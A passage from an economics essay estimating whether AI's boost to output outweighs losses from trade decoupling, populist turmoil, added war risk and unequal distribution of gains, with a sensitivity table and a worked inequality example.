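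The country is 2.2 per cent richer than it would have been without AI, and conflict has used up about two-thirds of the gain. Now suppose AI also adds one percentage point to the chance of a war that would cost 30 per cent of output. The expected loss is 0.3 per cent, and the net gain falls to 1.9 per cent. Other assumptions give very different answers:

| Assumptions | Net effect without war | Net effect with the added war risk |
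|---|---|---|
| AI causes half the decoupling loss and a fifth of the turmoil loss | +2.2% | +1.9% |
| AI causes a tenth of the decoupling loss and a twentieth of the turmoil loss | +5.9% | +5.6% |
| AI causes half of both losses | −0.9% | −1.2% |
| AI causes all of the decoupling loss and a fifth of the turmoil loss | −0.4% | −0.7% |
| As in the first row, but each loss has only a one-in-four chance of happening | +5.8% | +5.5% |
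| As in the first row, but AI adds 20% to output | +14.7% | +14.3% |
| As in the first row, but AI adds 1.5% to output | −3.0% | −3.3% |

If the other numbers stay as in the first row, the gain disappears once AI is responsible for about 41 per cent of the turmoil. No study could tell 20 per cent from 41 per cent, so the calculation cannot show whether the balance is positive. Still, anyone who thinks politics will cancel the gains must expect AI to bring only a modest gain, conflict to be severe, and AI to cause a large share of that conflict.

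The first row is also pessimistic in treating a deep split in world trade and a long period of populist rule as certain. It may count some damage twice, because populist governments often raise tariffs and the 10 per cent loss already includes the effect of those tariffs. It leaves out any benefit from military research. If rivalry raised AI's contribution from 7 to 8 per cent through such research, the net gain would be 3.2 per cent instead of 2.2.

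The calculation may be too optimistic because it treats decoupling and war as separate risks. *The Fragmentation Paradox* (Mayer, Mejean and Thoenig, 2025) links them by combining a model of trade with a model of two governments bargaining over a dispute. In the combined model, when the United States depends less on Chinese goods, it would lose less from a war and can bargain harder. But both governments then have less reason to hold back, so war becomes more likely. In the main version, taking this danger into account lowers the best American tariff on Chinese goods from 13 to 8 per cent. If AI encourages decoupling, it could therefore add to the risk of war even without any direct military effect.

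### Why the shares are the weakest numbers

Economists based the 7, 5 and 10 per cent figures on at least some measurement, but nobody has measured how much of the decoupling or the turmoil is due to AI. The tariff war with China and the rise of populism both began before modern chatbots existed, which suggests that AI's share of the conflict so far is small. Its share of future conflict could be larger, especially if many people lose their jobs.

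The cost of some disputes cannot be correctly divided between AI and great-power rivalry. The United States would not have restricted AI chips if AI did not exist, and it would not have restricted their sale to China if it did not see China as a rival. Because the controls depended on both causes, one economist could blame AI for the whole cost and another could blame the rivalry, and neither would be wrong. Dividing the cost into halves or fifths hides this problem by treating the two causes as if they add up.

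After enough elections, researchers could estimate AI's share of the domestic turmoil by comparing places more and less exposed to it, as others did for robots and threshing machines. They can't do this for relations between the United States and China, because there is no comparable pair of powers without AI.

### What the averages hide

Even an accurate average would not show who gains and who loses. Kurtenbach reports that 32 countries accounted for 95 per cent of world growth in the IMF's October forecast, compared with 54 in April. Countries that sell AI equipment were doing well, while poorer countries that import energy were struggling. A split into blocs would hurt many of the same poorer countries most, so the world could gain overall while people who get little from AI suffer large losses.

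The same is true within countries. American workers already receive a shrinking share of national income, and economists in the survey expected the richest tenth of households to hold 80 per cent of wealth by 2050 under the rapid scenario. Suppose ten people each earn $100 a day, and AI raises one person's earnings by $160 but cuts the other nine people's by $10 each. Total income rises by $70, or 7 per cent, although nine of the ten people are poorer.

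Those nine people may well vote for somebody who promises to stop AI or punish its owners, so an unequal gain makes the political losses larger. A tax of $90 on the winner would repay everyone else and still leave the winner $70 better off. Governments may find it harder to pay for this compensation during a military rivalry. The IMF found that social spending falls during wartime defence build-ups, and warned that such cuts could lead to unrest.
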